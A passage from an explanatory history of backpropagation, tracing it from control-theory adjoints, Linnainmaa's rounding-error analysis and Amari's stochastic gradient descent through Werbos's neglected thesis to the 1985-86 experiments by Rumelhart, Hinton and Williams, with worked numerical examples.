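| 3 | 3 | 3 | −7 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the adjoints are $x_3 - 10 = -7$ and $v_3 = 3$. Position affects only the next position, so its adjoint passes back unchanged. Speed affects both the next position and the next speed, so its adjoint is the sum of the two adjoints in the row below. A push affects only the next speed, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each push equals the adjoint of that speed. These derivatives are −11, −4 and 3, so the first push should increase a lot, the second should increase a little, and the third should decrease. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the pushes to 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7 and lowers the loss from 29 to 18.5. Many more steps bring the pushes to 5, 0 and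 −5, which make the cart accelerate, coast and then brake.

### Time steps as layers

The first derivations of this method came from the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics that looks for whole curves instead of single numbers. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus published a simpler one that needs only the chain rule, as Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, points out. The argument is short when time runs in steps and the loss depends only on the final state. Let $x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t)$, and let $V_t(x)$ be the loss that results from being in state $x$ at time $t$ and keeping the present controls from then on. Being in state $x$ now leads to the same loss as being in the state that follows it one step later:

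$$V_t(x) = V_{t+1}\bigl(g(x, u_t)\bigr).$$

Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial V_t}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial V_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_t} = \frac{\partial V_{t+1}}{\partial x_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial u_t}.$$

The first equation computes each adjoint from the next one, and the second gives the gradient with respect to the control. Yann LeCun later derived backpropagation the older way, using Lagrange multipliers.

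A layered network is a control problem of this form:

| Control problem | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Time step | Layer |
| State | Summed inputs of the units in a layer |
| Control | Weights |
| Law of motion | Activation functions and weighted sums |
| Loss on the final state | Loss on the output |
| Adjoint | Error signals |

If the summed inputs of one layer are the state $s$, the next state consists of the sums $\sum_j w_{kj} f(s_j)$. The derivative of the $k$-th sum with respect to $s_j$ is $w_{kj} f'(s_j)$. Putting this into Dreyfus's first equation gives

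$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k,$$

which is exactly the recursion for hidden units. His second equation gives $\delta_k\,y_j$ for the weights.

The control formulas from the early 1960s also apply to training a network, even though an engineer can tailor a control to a single flight and a network has to use the same weights for every training example. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, showed this by joining all the examples into one large network, with one component of the output for each example. With a thousand examples, the state becomes a thousand times as long, but the same control applies to every part of it, so this is a standard control problem in discrete time. The parts don't interact, so each example has its own backward pass.

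The control engineers had the backward pass, the gradient and the repeated small corrections. According to Schmidhuber, their method was also efficient in that it reused the results of later steps. But it went strictly from one step to the previous one, using the full table of derivatives between them (the Jacobian matrix). If a state has 1,000 components and each depends on only 10 components of the state before, that table has a million entries, of which 990,000 are zero. The published methods did not explicitly exploit these zeros, and they did not provide for connections that skip a step, such as the direct ones from input to output in the XOR network described earlier. An engineer could have handled such connections by carrying the inputs along as extra parts of the state, and Schmidhuber allows that improvements of this kind may have seemed obvious at the time.

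I don't think either omission is serious for an ordinary layered network. It matters more that these engineers wanted a good trajectory for a known system and weren't looking for a machine that could learn from examples.

### Rounding errors in Helsinki

Seppo Linnainmaa enrolled in the University of Helsinki's first computer science class in 1967. Heavy computing jobs required a trip to Copenhagen, which had a larger computer, and Griewank reports that the idea for the method came to Linnainmaa in a park there in 1970. His master's thesis that year was about rounding errors. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so almost every operation introduces a small error, which later operations may shrink or magnify. Linnainmaa wanted to know how much all these errors affect the final result.

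Suppose a calculation produces the intermediate values $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and rounding changes each $u_i$ by a small amount $\epsilon_i$. To a first approximation, the error in the final result is

$$\sum_i \bar u_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the derivative of the result with respect to $u_i$. These are the quantities that reverse mode computes.

For example, a machine that keeps four digits might compute $1000 \times (\sqrt{1001} - \sqrt{1000})$. The correct answer is about 15.81, but the machine rounds the two roots to 31.64 and 31.62, subtracts to get 0.02, and returns 20. Working backward from the result gives derivatives of 1,000 for the difference, 1,000 for the first root and −1,000 for the second. Rounding raised the first root by about 0.0014 and lowered the second by about 0.0028, so the two errors add about 1.4 and 2.8 to the result, which accounts for the whole error of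 4.2. The subtraction and multiplication introduced no new rounding errors, but multiplying by 1,000 magnified the errors in the roots.

In practice nobody knows the individual errors, because finding them would require the exact values. But the machine's precision limits the size of each error relative to $u_i$, so the derivatives can still be used to estimate the worst case. In the example, with a relative error of at most 0.0005 per operation, the worst-case estimate is about 32.

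Linnainmaa worked backward because many small changes affect a single result, as in training a network. He needed the derivative of that result with respect to every intermediate value. In training, the corresponding numbers, called error signals, are used only to calculate the derivatives for the weights.

His version was also more general than the one from control theory. It treated a calculation as a graph of operations, in which a value could feed into any later operation, and the backward pass followed only the connections that existed. The thesis included a FORTRAN program. Schmidhuber's survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), calls it apparently the first explicit description of efficient backpropagation in arbitrary networks, including sparsely connected ones, although the thesis does not mention neural networks.

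Linnainmaa also recommended the backward order for any function with far fewer outputs than inputs, but he never promoted it as an efficient way to compute gradients. He was studying rounding error, and although his studies had included optimisation, it had not particularly interested him. A master's thesis in Finnish was unlikely to reach people who needed gradients, and he did not publish any of its results in English until 1976, when some appeared in the numerical analysis journal *BIT*. Griewank says there was little response until he telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. By then Linnainmaa had worked on artificial intelligence for years, at first simulating and optimising transport systems.

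He may not have been the first to find the general method. According to Griewank, Ostrowski (also spelled Ostrovskii) had discovered it about five years earlier and used it for models of chemical processes. The publication that Griewank and Schmidhuber cite dates from 1971, so the earlier date depends on Griewank's account. Ostrowski and his co-authors also suggested a form of checkpointing, long before anyone used it for deep networks.

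Designers of electronic circuits came to the method through control theory. Griewank describes how Gary Hachtel and colleagues used the adjoint equation to improve circuits, dividing time into steps and computing gradients in reverse. He thinks this may have been the first work to make clear the close connection between the continuous adjoint and reverse mode. The two can still give different gradients. Dividing the state equation and the adjoint equation into steps separately may give only an approximate gradient of the loss that the computer calculates, while differentiating the steps themselves gives the exact one. Neural networks avoid this problem because their layers are already separate steps.

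### Amari's learning machine

Amari had the learning problem that was missing from the other work. His 1967 paper, *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers*, is mostly about classifiers that make their decision from a single weighted sum, but its approach is more general. Choose a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, take one example at a time, and change each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w},$$

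where $\ell$ is the loss on that example. This is stochastic gradient descent. A single step may go in a bad direction, but on average the steps follow the gradient of the expected loss. In an abstract written a quarter of a century later, Amari (1993), in *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method*, describes the old paper as having proposed the method "for general multilayer networks". For hidden units, this requires graded outputs in place of the threshold that had defeated Rosenblatt and Widrow. A simulation with his student Saito, which appeared in a Japanese book by Amari in 1968, trained a network with two layers of adjustable weights.

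Amari also analysed how such learning behaves over time. The main trade-off already appears with one weight $w$ that has to settle at the average of some noisy numbers $z$, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - z)^2$. Each step moves $w$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the latest number. The average distance from the goal shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta$ per step, but $w$ never comes to rest. Its variance settles at

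$$\frac{\eta}{2 - \eta}\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the numbers. With $\eta = 0.1$, it takes about 22 steps to cut the average distance to a tenth, and the remaining variance is about 5% of $\sigma^2$. With $\eta = 0.01$, it takes about 229 steps, and the remaining variance is 0.5%. Larger steps are faster and less accurate.

This work seems to have lacked a general and efficient way to compute $\partial \ell / \partial w$. Stochastic gradient descent works with derivatives from any source, and for a small network with two adjustable layers one can write them out by hand. Amari (1993) calls backpropagation learning a type of the stochastic descent method "known in the sixties", which is fair for the update rule but doesn't establish who had the backward pass. Schmidhuber lists the 1967 paper among early discussions of gradient descent in multi-stage systems, and dates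 the first application of efficient backpropagation to neural networks to 1981.

From 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and his colleagues in Ukraine trained networks with many layers without solving the credit assignment problem. They built each network one layer at a time, fitting each new layer by regression, the standard statistical method for matching a formula to data. Each new unit had a target because it was fitted to predict the desired final output directly. Earlier layers stayed fixed once later ones had been added, with no error signal sent back to improve them.

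### The same discovery, again and again

The control engineers' gradient method and Amari's learning problem would have fitted together in 1967. Dreyfus came close in 1973, when he used the backward calculation to adapt the parameters of a control system, but each field kept largely to its own journals and its own names for things. People went on finding reverse mode for themselves:

- In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it through compiler design. Bill Gear had asked him to write software that would generate efficient derivative code for difficult differential equations.
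- In 1983 Baur and Strassen came to it by studying how many arithmetic operations a calculation needs. Many computer scientists still know reverse mode as the Baur-Strassen method.
- In the summer of 1987 Griewank had just arrived at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, when his colleague Jorge Moré challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed at about the same cost as the function itself. He rediscovered reverse mode instead.

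By then, backpropagation had been famous among neural network researchers for a year. Dreyfus's paper connecting it to Kelley and Bryson's work followed in 1990 in the *Journal of Guidance, Control, and Dynamics*, which control engineers were more likely to read than neural network researchers were.

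## What did Paul Werbos contribute, and why was it ignored for years?

By about 1971 Paul Werbos, a graduate student in applied mathematics at Harvard, had a backward pass and a learning network to use it on. His 1974 thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, proved the method for a very general class of systems and applied it to political forecasting, but hardly anyone working on learning machines read it.

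Werbos said he started from Freud's idea that if A leads to B, an emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the strength of the link. If the charge is a derivative and the strength of the link is a weight, this is one term of the recursion for error signals. Werbos published a linear version in 1968, which he later called clumsy.

### Direct and total effects

When Werbos showed the method to the Harvard faculty in 1972, they doubted that such complicated calculations were valid. Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time*, a tutorial from 1990, calls this concern legitimate, and a small example of his shows where the difficulty lies:

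$$z_2 = 4z_1, \qquad z_3 = 3z_1 + 5z_2.$$

Suppose $z_2 = 4z_1$ and $z_3 = 3z_1 + 5z_2$. The direct effect of $z_1$ on $z_3$ is 3, the rate at which $z_3$ changes when $z_2$ is held fixed. The total effect is 23, because $z_2$ also changes with $z_1$, and substituting the first equation into the second gives $z_3 = 23z_1$. For example, if $z_1$ rises from 1 to 2 and $z_2$ stays at 4, $z_3$ rises from 23 to 26. If $z_2$ rises to 8, as the first equation requires, $z_3$ rises to 46.

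The usual notation for partial derivatives has one symbol for both, which invites mistakes in a model with hundreds of equations. Werbos added a plus sign for the total effect and called it an ordered derivative, because it requires a system whose values can be computed one after another, each from earlier ones. His chain rule for ordered derivatives is

$$\frac{\partial^+ L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial^+ L}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i}.$$

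This is the reverse-mode rule, with the direct effect on the loss $L$ written as a separate term. In the example, with $z_3$ as the target, the total effect of $z_2$ is 5, and the total effect of $z_1$ is $3 + 5 \times 4 = 23$.

Linnainmaa had written down the same rule four years earlier. Werbos put the weights at the start of the list of variables, so one backward pass gives their derivatives along with all the others. His rule also uses the same formula for output units and hidden units. A hidden unit is a variable whose direct effect on the loss is zero, and a unit that feeds both the output and other units affects the loss both directly and through those other units.

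Werbos called the backward pass "dynamic feedback". His thesis cited related work in control theory. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model* (1988), he says he could have derived his formulation from that work but found it easier to prove the rule directly.

### Forecasting nationalism

Werbos's thesis adviser was the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who had a theory of how communication within and between populations shapes nationalism. In the Mind Matters News interview *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), Werbos recalls Deutsch telling the doubtful committee that dozens of graduate students had failed to turn this theory into mathematics that worked, and that if the new method succeeded, that should be enough for a PhD.

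Standard software could already fit Deutsch's model by ordinary least squares, without Werbos's method. But least squares predicts each year from the true figures for the year before, whereas a ten-year forecast has to build on its own earlier forecasts, so errors accumulate. Werbos wanted to choose the parameters that gave the smallest errors over many years at once. A parameter then affects a late forecast both directly and through all the forecasts before it, so fitting the model requires calculating each parameter's total effect. His method calculated all these effects in one pass, which made this kind of fitting practical. He reported that in later forecasting work, methods other than least squares cut errors by half.

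A joint Harvard and MIT project hired Werbos to build backpropagation into the Time-Series Processor, a statistics package. The package's 1975 manual was one of the first places where the method appeared in print.

### How far the thesis deals with neural networks

According to Werbos's 1988 paper, he circulated a version of backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 and 1972 that was essentially equivalent to the method that became famous in 1986. Much of the scientific community found neural networks neither interesting nor acceptable, so he generalised the method for conventional forecasting, and this became his thesis. The thesis started from the idea that any set of functional relations can be seen as a network, and that adapting a neural network's weights is a special case of estimating a model's parameters. It is often called the first description of how to train a neural network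 by backpropagation, including by Mind Matters News, but his own papers support a narrower claim.

The thesis does mention the special case of neural networks. Schmidhuber describes section 5.5.1 as "preliminary, NN-specific discussion" and dates the first application to neural networks to 1981. That year, Werbos presented a survey at a conference on modelling and optimisation, published as *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (Werbos, 1982). Its abstract lists "neuron modelling" last among the applications. The 1990 tutorial evidently refers to this paper as the first published one to discuss backpropagation at length as a way to adapt neural networks. The paper proposed a unit that outputs 0 when its summed input is negative, the sum itself between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. The slope is then either 1 or 0, which makes the backward pass very simple.

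Some later statements claim more for the thesis. The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* says that, for his thesis, he proposed neural networks that learn which actions give good results in the long run. This fits the plan he took to the faculty in 1972 better than the thesis he submitted. In 2021 Werbos said that neural networks were among the applications he had planned, and that he had "pretty much implemented all of them" by the end. But in the same interview he said that the first application was to econometric models, not neural networks, and the only application his 1988 paper reports from the thesis is the nationalism model. His general theorem, which covers neural networks, therefore dates from 1974, and his first full treatment of neural networks in print dates from 1982.

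### Backpropagation through time

A forecasting model that uses its own earlier forecasts is a recurrent network, meaning its units receive signals from previous time steps. Werbos's tutorial explains why this memory is useful. A system that predicts the next moment only from its current input cannot predict that a ball that has rolled under a table will come out the other side, because nothing in that input indicates that the hidden ball exists.

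The connections in a recurrent network form loops, and backpropagation needs a definite order of calculation. The solution is to treat the same unit at different times as different variables. This "unrolls" the network into a series of copies, one for each time step, with connections running only from earlier copies to later ones. Suppose that $w_{ji}$ are the ordinary weights and $v_{ji}$ are the weights on signals from the previous time step:

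$$s_j(t) = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i(t) + \sum_i v_{ji}\,y_i(t-1), \qquad y_j(t) = f(s_j(t)).$$

A unit's output now affects the loss in up to three ways: directly, through other units at the same time, and through units one step later. Its error signal adds up all three:

$$\delta_j(t) = f'(s_j(t))\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j(t)} + \sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k(t) + \sum_k v_{kj}\,\delta_k(t+1)\right).$$

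Because of the last term, the calculation has to start at the final time step and work back to the first. All the copies share the same weights, so the derivative for a weight is the sum of its contributions at every step:

$$\frac{\partial^+ E}{\partial v_{ji}} = \sum_t \delta_j(t)\,y_i(t-1).$$

This is the control engineers' backward pass, with a single set of weights in place of a separate control for each moment.

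The smallest example is one unit with no activation function, which adds its input $u_t$ to a fraction $v$ of its previous output: $y_t = v\,y_{t-1} + u_t$. Its output starts at 0, $v$ is 0.5, and the inputs are 4, 4 and 1. The loss depends only on the last output, as in recognising a word once the speaker has finished it. The target is 8 and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_3 - 8)^2$.

| Time | Input | Output | Error signal | Previous output | Contribution to the derivative |
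|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 | −8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The final error signal is $4 - 8 = -4$, and each earlier one is half the next, because a change in the output passes to the next step at half strength. Over hundreds of steps, this halving would shrink the signal to almost nothing. The derivative for $v$ is −32. Counting only the direct effect of $v$ on the last output would give −24, because it would ignore that a larger $v$ would also have raised the previous output. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 changes $v$ to 0.82, raises the final output from 4 to about 7, and cuts the loss from 8 to 0.53.

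Werbos found that recurrent networks usually need much smaller training steps than ordinary networks. He also found that it can help to hold the weights on past signals at zero at first, then gradually allow them to change.

The tutorial also applies the method to control. One network chooses actions, a second predicts their effects, and a function scores the results. The backward pass runs from the score through the predictions to the actions, and only the first network's weights change. A robot arm could learn to save energy this way, even though nobody can specify the correct movement at each moment. Werbos says his thesis had already described how to differentiate such a combined system.

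### The committee, Minsky and the unpublished reports

Most of what we know about what happened to these ideas in the 1970s comes from Werbos himself, especially from a 1993 interview in the oral history *Talking Nets*. He was recalling events from about twenty years earlier and had an obvious interest in how people saw them.

In this account, Werbos first offered the method as a paper for a computer course, after another project had failed. Yu-Chi Ho, who had taught optimal control with Bryson in 1963, was sceptical and told him to prove some theorems first. His thesis committee later wanted an established researcher to vouch for him. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on mathematical models of the brain, told him that the work was either wrong or already done.

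Marvin Minsky objected on biological grounds. Werbos brought recordings from a neurophysiology textbook of nerve cells firing in volleys of varying strength, and argued that they justified a unit with a smooth output. Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron either fires or doesn't, and that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. Werbos then wrote a paper on just the multilayer network and its backward pass. The committee accepted that it would work, but now found it too trivial for a Harvard PhD. He lost his funding and lived for three months on little more than soup before Deutsch's forecasting problem gave him a way to continue.

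The accounts differ in some details. Ho is on the thesis committee in the 1993 interview but not in the 2021 one. In 2021 Werbos said he had offered to make Minsky a co-author, but he told Olazaran-Rodriguez that Minsky had dismissed the work as unpromising and didn't want Werbos at MIT. The objection about all-or-none neurons appears in both the 1993 interview and the account Olazaran-Rodriguez recorded.

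Some independent support comes from Olazaran-Rodriguez's interview with Minsky. When asked about research funding in the early 1960s, Minsky mentioned somebody who had thought of backpropagation early, and agreed when Olazaran-Rodriguez suggested Werbos. Minsky called the idea trivial and impractical, since it typically took 100,000 repetitions and was likely to get stuck. This confirms that he knew of the idea and thought little of it, but his reasons here were about computing, not biology.

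After his PhD, Werbos tested a model that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built to forecast conflicts. On data from Latin America, it explained 0.16% of the variation in conflict, and about 5% after much adjustment. By his account, DARPA disliked this result, and somebody kept his full report, which described backpropagation in detail, out of the government's document system. A 1978 journal article announced a way to calculate all the derivatives in a single pass, but the appendix that explained it was left out because of a page limit.

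Werbos moved to the Department of Energy, where in 1981 he used the method to find the sources of uncertainty in a model of the natural gas market. The findings reflected badly on the model, and he says he didn't get permission to publish them until around 1986. They appeared in 1988.

### Why so few people noticed

Werbos must have lost readers because of his thesis's title and field. The pattern recognition researcher Laveen Kanal later recalled that an enthusiastic Werbos visited him in the spring of 1975 and lent him a copy, which disappeared under other papers on Kanal's desk. Kanal wondered whether he would have paid more attention to a title about training multilayer neural networks, or whether he was so "tuned away" from the subject that it would have made no difference. When Wiley reprinted the thesis as *The roots of backpropagation* (1994), the new subtitle listed neural networks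 before political forecasting.

Delayed publication also mattered, but it cannot explain why Werbos's work was ignored after 1982. By then he had published a paper that covered neural networks, in a volume for specialists in optimisation. Its abstract referred readers to an office at the Department of Energy in Washington for the derivations.

The low standing of neural networks explains more of the neglect, because it contributed to several of the other obstacles. Werbos gave it as his reason for turning to forecasting, which in turn shaped the title of his thesis. Olazaran-Rodriguez concludes that Werbos was not powerful enough to overcome the resistance while the case against perceptrons seemed settled. Seymour Papert told Olazaran-Rodriguez that backpropagation would have made no difference in the 1960s or 1970s, since everybody knew about hill-climbing (improving a system by small steps)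 and nobody was paying attention. Papert's explanation leaves out the hard part, which was computing the gradient for hidden units.

Minsky and Papert also disagreed about whether the computers of the time were good enough. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, while Papert said the 1986 experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s without much funding. If Papert is right, Werbos could have made a much stronger case with a small network that learned a task no perceptron can do. His early published results were forecasts and an analysis of a gas market, which gave sceptics little reason to reconsider hidden units.

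Werbos's work drew attention only after others had rediscovered the method. The engineer David Parker did so in 1982, and Baydin and colleagues report that nobody appreciated Werbos's work until Parker came across it.

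## What did Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show in 1985 and 1986?

David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out backpropagation in 1982 without knowing about Werbos. He published it in a September 1985 report with his colleague Ronald Williams and with Geoffrey Hinton, who by then was at Carnegie Mellon University. A paper of less than four pages followed in *Nature* on 9 October 1986. The method was no more general than the one in Werbos's thesis, but the two texts added experiments in which hidden units came to represent features that nobody had built into the data.

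### From one layer to several

Rumelhart had read *Perceptrons* and wanted a way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. He knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send errors back through a network, but he thought the procedure was unprincipled. *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993) contains his account of what he did instead.

Rumelhart started from the Widrow-Hoff rule, which he called the delta rule. The rule extends easily to hidden layers when all the units are linear, because a change in a hidden unit reaches the output only by being multiplied by weights. So he pretended that the units were linear, worked out how to train them, and then put the sigmoids back in. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so the only correction needed is to multiply by the sigmoid's slope, $f'(s)$. This gives the recursion for error signals,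 and Rumelhart called the result the generalized delta rule.

Rumelhart made little use of backpropagation at first. He went to a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983 with slides for two talks, one on backpropagation and one on competitive learning, a method that trains hidden units without any targets. At the last minute he decided to give the talk on competitive learning. When he and James McClelland modelled how people learn the past tenses of English verbs, they designed the input features by hand so that a single layer of weights would be enough.

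### Why Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines

Rumelhart told Hinton about the rule in 1982, and Hinton argued that it wouldn't work. In his interview for *Talking Nets*, Hinton says his first argument was Rosenblatt's point that hidden units that start out identical stay identical. His second was that gradient descent would get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve but that is worse than some other set further away. He then used a backpropagation program to look for an effect in which a network relearns something it has partly forgotten much faster than it first learned it. The effect didn't appear, and he lost interest.

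Hinton had also found something he liked better. A Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and David Ackley, is a network whose units switch on and off at random, with a probability that depends on their summed input. Every connection works in both directions with the same weight. Training compares two phases. In one, the experimenter holds the output units at their correct values, and in the other they run freely. If units $i$ and $j$ are on together in a fraction $p^+_{ij}$ of the time in the first phase and $p^-_{ij}$ in the second, the weight between them changes by

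$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(p^+_{ij} - p^-_{ij}).$$

The Boltzmann machine learning rule also trains hidden units, and each weight needs only information from the two units it connects. Hinton thought this must be how the brain works. In an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, he says he withdrew as an author of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book he had been preparing with Rumelhart and McClelland, because he considered backpropagation "a silly idea" and Boltzmann machines the future. He adds that this was a mistake.

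The rule needs many samples because it subtracts one noisy measurement from another. Suppose two units are on together 52% of the time in the first phase and 50% in the second. With 100 independent samples from each phase, the typical error in the difference is about 7 percentage points, more than three times the difference. Reducing the error to 1 point for a single small change to the weights takes about 5,000 samples per phase. Backpropagation computes an exact derivative with one forward and one backward pass.

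Boltzmann machines also got worse if Hinton trained them for too long. The rule assumes that the network has settled into a statistical equilibrium before anyone measures the fractions. As the weights grew, the network got stuck before reaching equilibrium, which made the measurements and the changes based on them wrong. Hinton spent more than a year on such problems. Sejnowski, meanwhile, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times as fast.

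Hinton eventually asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. They refused, using the arguments he had taught them, that real neurons send all-or-none signals and that units that send real numbers are ridiculous. He wrote the program himself in LISP over a weekend.

Hinton first tested backpropagation on the 8-3-8 encoder, which has eight input units, three hidden units and eight output units. Exactly one input is on at a time, and the network has to turn on the matching output. All the information has to pass through the three hidden units. In a Boltzmann machine these are either on or off, so a solution must use each of the eight binary codes from 000 to 111 once. Hinton looked at the weights, didn't see that structure, and concluded that backpropagation wasn't much good. He then looked at the error and found that it was zero, so the network had solved the task.

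The 1985 report prints a solution that makes his surprise understandable. The three hidden units represent the eight inputs as

$$(0.5,0,0),\ (0,1,0),\ (1,1,0),\ (1,1,1),\ (0,1,1),\ (0.5,0,1),\ (1,0,0.5),\ (0,0,0.5).$$

The codes are all different, so the output units can respond differently to each one, but half of them use a value that a unit in a Boltzmann machine can't take. Rumelhart and colleagues note that the network often learns the purely binary solution too.

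### Parker's derivation

David Parker, who did much of his work at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, reached the same method by another route. He followed his invention report, *Learning logic* (Parker, 1982), with a fuller technical report from MIT, *Learning-Logic* (Parker, 1985), in February 1985, seven months before Rumelhart's. In the 1985 report, Parker starts from the idea that a network should forget as little as possible when it learns something new, so each correction should change the weights as little as it can.

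His example has two output cells that both receive the output of a hidden cell. In the linear case, with input $f_4$, the hidden cell computes $f_3 = a_3f_4$, and the output cells compute $f_1 = a_1f_3$ and $f_2 = a_2f_3$. Small changes in the three weights change the outputs by

$$\Delta f_1 = f_3\,\Delta a_1 + a_1f_4\,\Delta a_3, \qquad \Delta f_2 = f_3\,\Delta a_2 + a_2f_4\,\Delta a_3.$$

Many combinations of changes would correct the outputs equally well. Parker looks for the one with the smallest $\Delta a_1^2 + \Delta a_2^2 + \Delta a_3^2$, using Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for minimising something under constraints. With multipliers proportional to the output errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the changes are proportional to

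$$e_1f_3, \qquad e_2f_3, \qquad (a_1e_1 + a_2e_2)\,f_4.$$

The hidden cell's error is therefore the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the weight from the hidden cell to that output. This is the recursion for hidden units without the slope factor, because these cells are linear. Parker also gives the nonlinear version.

Parker presented the method mainly as a theory of the brain. Real neurons conduct signals in only one direction, so errors can't travel back along the connections that brought the activity forward. Parker proposed that a second kind of cell carries the errors back and learns to estimate the weights it needs. He identified the two kinds with two types of neuron in the cortex. He also predicted computers that would need no programming and match the human mind, and offered a program for IBM personal computers for $20. He gave derivations and circuit diagrams, but no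 measured results from a trained network. Rumelhart and colleagues credit him with an independent derivation, and mention roughly similar work by Yann LeCun.

### What the networks of 1985 learned

In the 1985 report, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams dealt with some practical matters that the derivation leaves open. They answered Hinton's first objection by starting with small random weights, between −0.3 and 0.3 in one experiment, so that no two hidden units began alike. They used targets of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1, because a sigmoid reaches 0 or 1 only if its weights are infinitely large.

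Step size was harder. The loss often has the shape of a long ravine, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently toward the solution. Large steps bounce from side to side, and small ones take forever to get along the floor. Rumelhart and colleagues added a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous change to each new one, which they called momentum:

$$\Delta w(n+1) = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} + \alpha\,\Delta w(n).$$

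They usually set $\alpha$ to about 0.9. If the derivative stays the same from step to step, the weight changes grow to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times their size without momentum, or ten times. If the derivative switches sign at every step, the changes shrink to $1/(1+\alpha)$ times that size, or about half. The weights therefore move faster along the ravine and oscillate less across it.

The first task was XOR. In the solution that the report prints, the hidden unit has a weight of −6.4 from each input and a bias of 2.2. The output unit has a bias of 6.3, weights of −4.2 from the inputs and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. Running the network forward gives:

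| Inputs | Hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

In the hand-made network described earlier, the hidden unit detects when both inputs are on. Here, training produced a different solution that nobody had specified. The hidden unit detects when both inputs are off, and the inputs themselves switch the output off when both are on.

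This run took 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and report only two failures. Both happened in networks with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output, and both ended at the same local minimum, with an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns. Yves Chauvin, a student, found that adding hidden units sped up learning, from about 245 sweeps with two units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from 450 sweeps to 68, but larger steps made learning unstable.

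The other tasks were harder, though not much larger. Each number of sweeps below comes from a single run or is an upper limit, except for the range given for T or C.

| Task | Patterns | Hidden units | Step size | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 558 |
| Parity of four inputs | 16 | 4 | 0.5 | 2,825 |
| Four patterns through one unit | 4 | 1, then 4 | 0.05 | 5,226 |
| Symmetry of six inputs | 64 | 2 | 0.1 | 1,208 |
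| Adding two 2-bit numbers | 16 | 3 | 0.5 | 3,020 |
| Negation | 16 | 3 | 0.25 | under 5,000 |
| T or C | 8 | a grid | not given | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Completing sequences | 20 | 30 | 0.02 | 260 |

The parity task is to decide whether the number of active inputs is odd. It is difficult because changing any single input changes the answer, so the most similar patterns always need different outputs. The trained network solved it by counting the inputs that were off. One hidden unit came on if at least one was off, another if at least two were, and so on. The hidden units' weights to the output alternated in sign, so each additional active unit cancelled the effect of the one before. The researchers didn't know of this solution until they looked at the network.

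In the third task, two input units fed a single hidden unit, which was the only input to the rest of the network. That unit needed four different levels of activity to distinguish the four input patterns, and training produced levels of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. In the negation task, the network had to copy three inputs to the output, or reverse all three if a fourth input was on. It solved this as three separate XOR problems.

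Addition was the one task that failed regularly. Two hidden units are enough in principle, one for each carry, with one unit receiving the other's output. About half the time, the network learned to use the receiving unit for the lower digit's carry. The other unit then had no access to that carry, and the network output 4 for 3 + 3. With a third hidden unit, learning succeeded every time.

In the T-or-C task, the network had to tell a block letter T from a block C anywhere on a grid and in any of four orientations. Each hidden unit received input from a 3-by-3 patch of the grid. All the hidden units had to use the same nine weights, so training added up the weight changes from every patch and applied the total to each unit. Different runs produced different solutions. In the most common one, every hidden unit was on unless part of the letter fell within its patch. Because a T sticks out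 more than a C, it turned off 21 units instead of 20, and the output unit used that difference to tell the letters apart.

The networks tended to develop units that turn others off. At the start of training, the hidden units are as likely to make the output worse as better, and the safest output for a yes-or-no question is 0.5. Turning off the hidden units is an easy way to produce that output, so training usually does this first.

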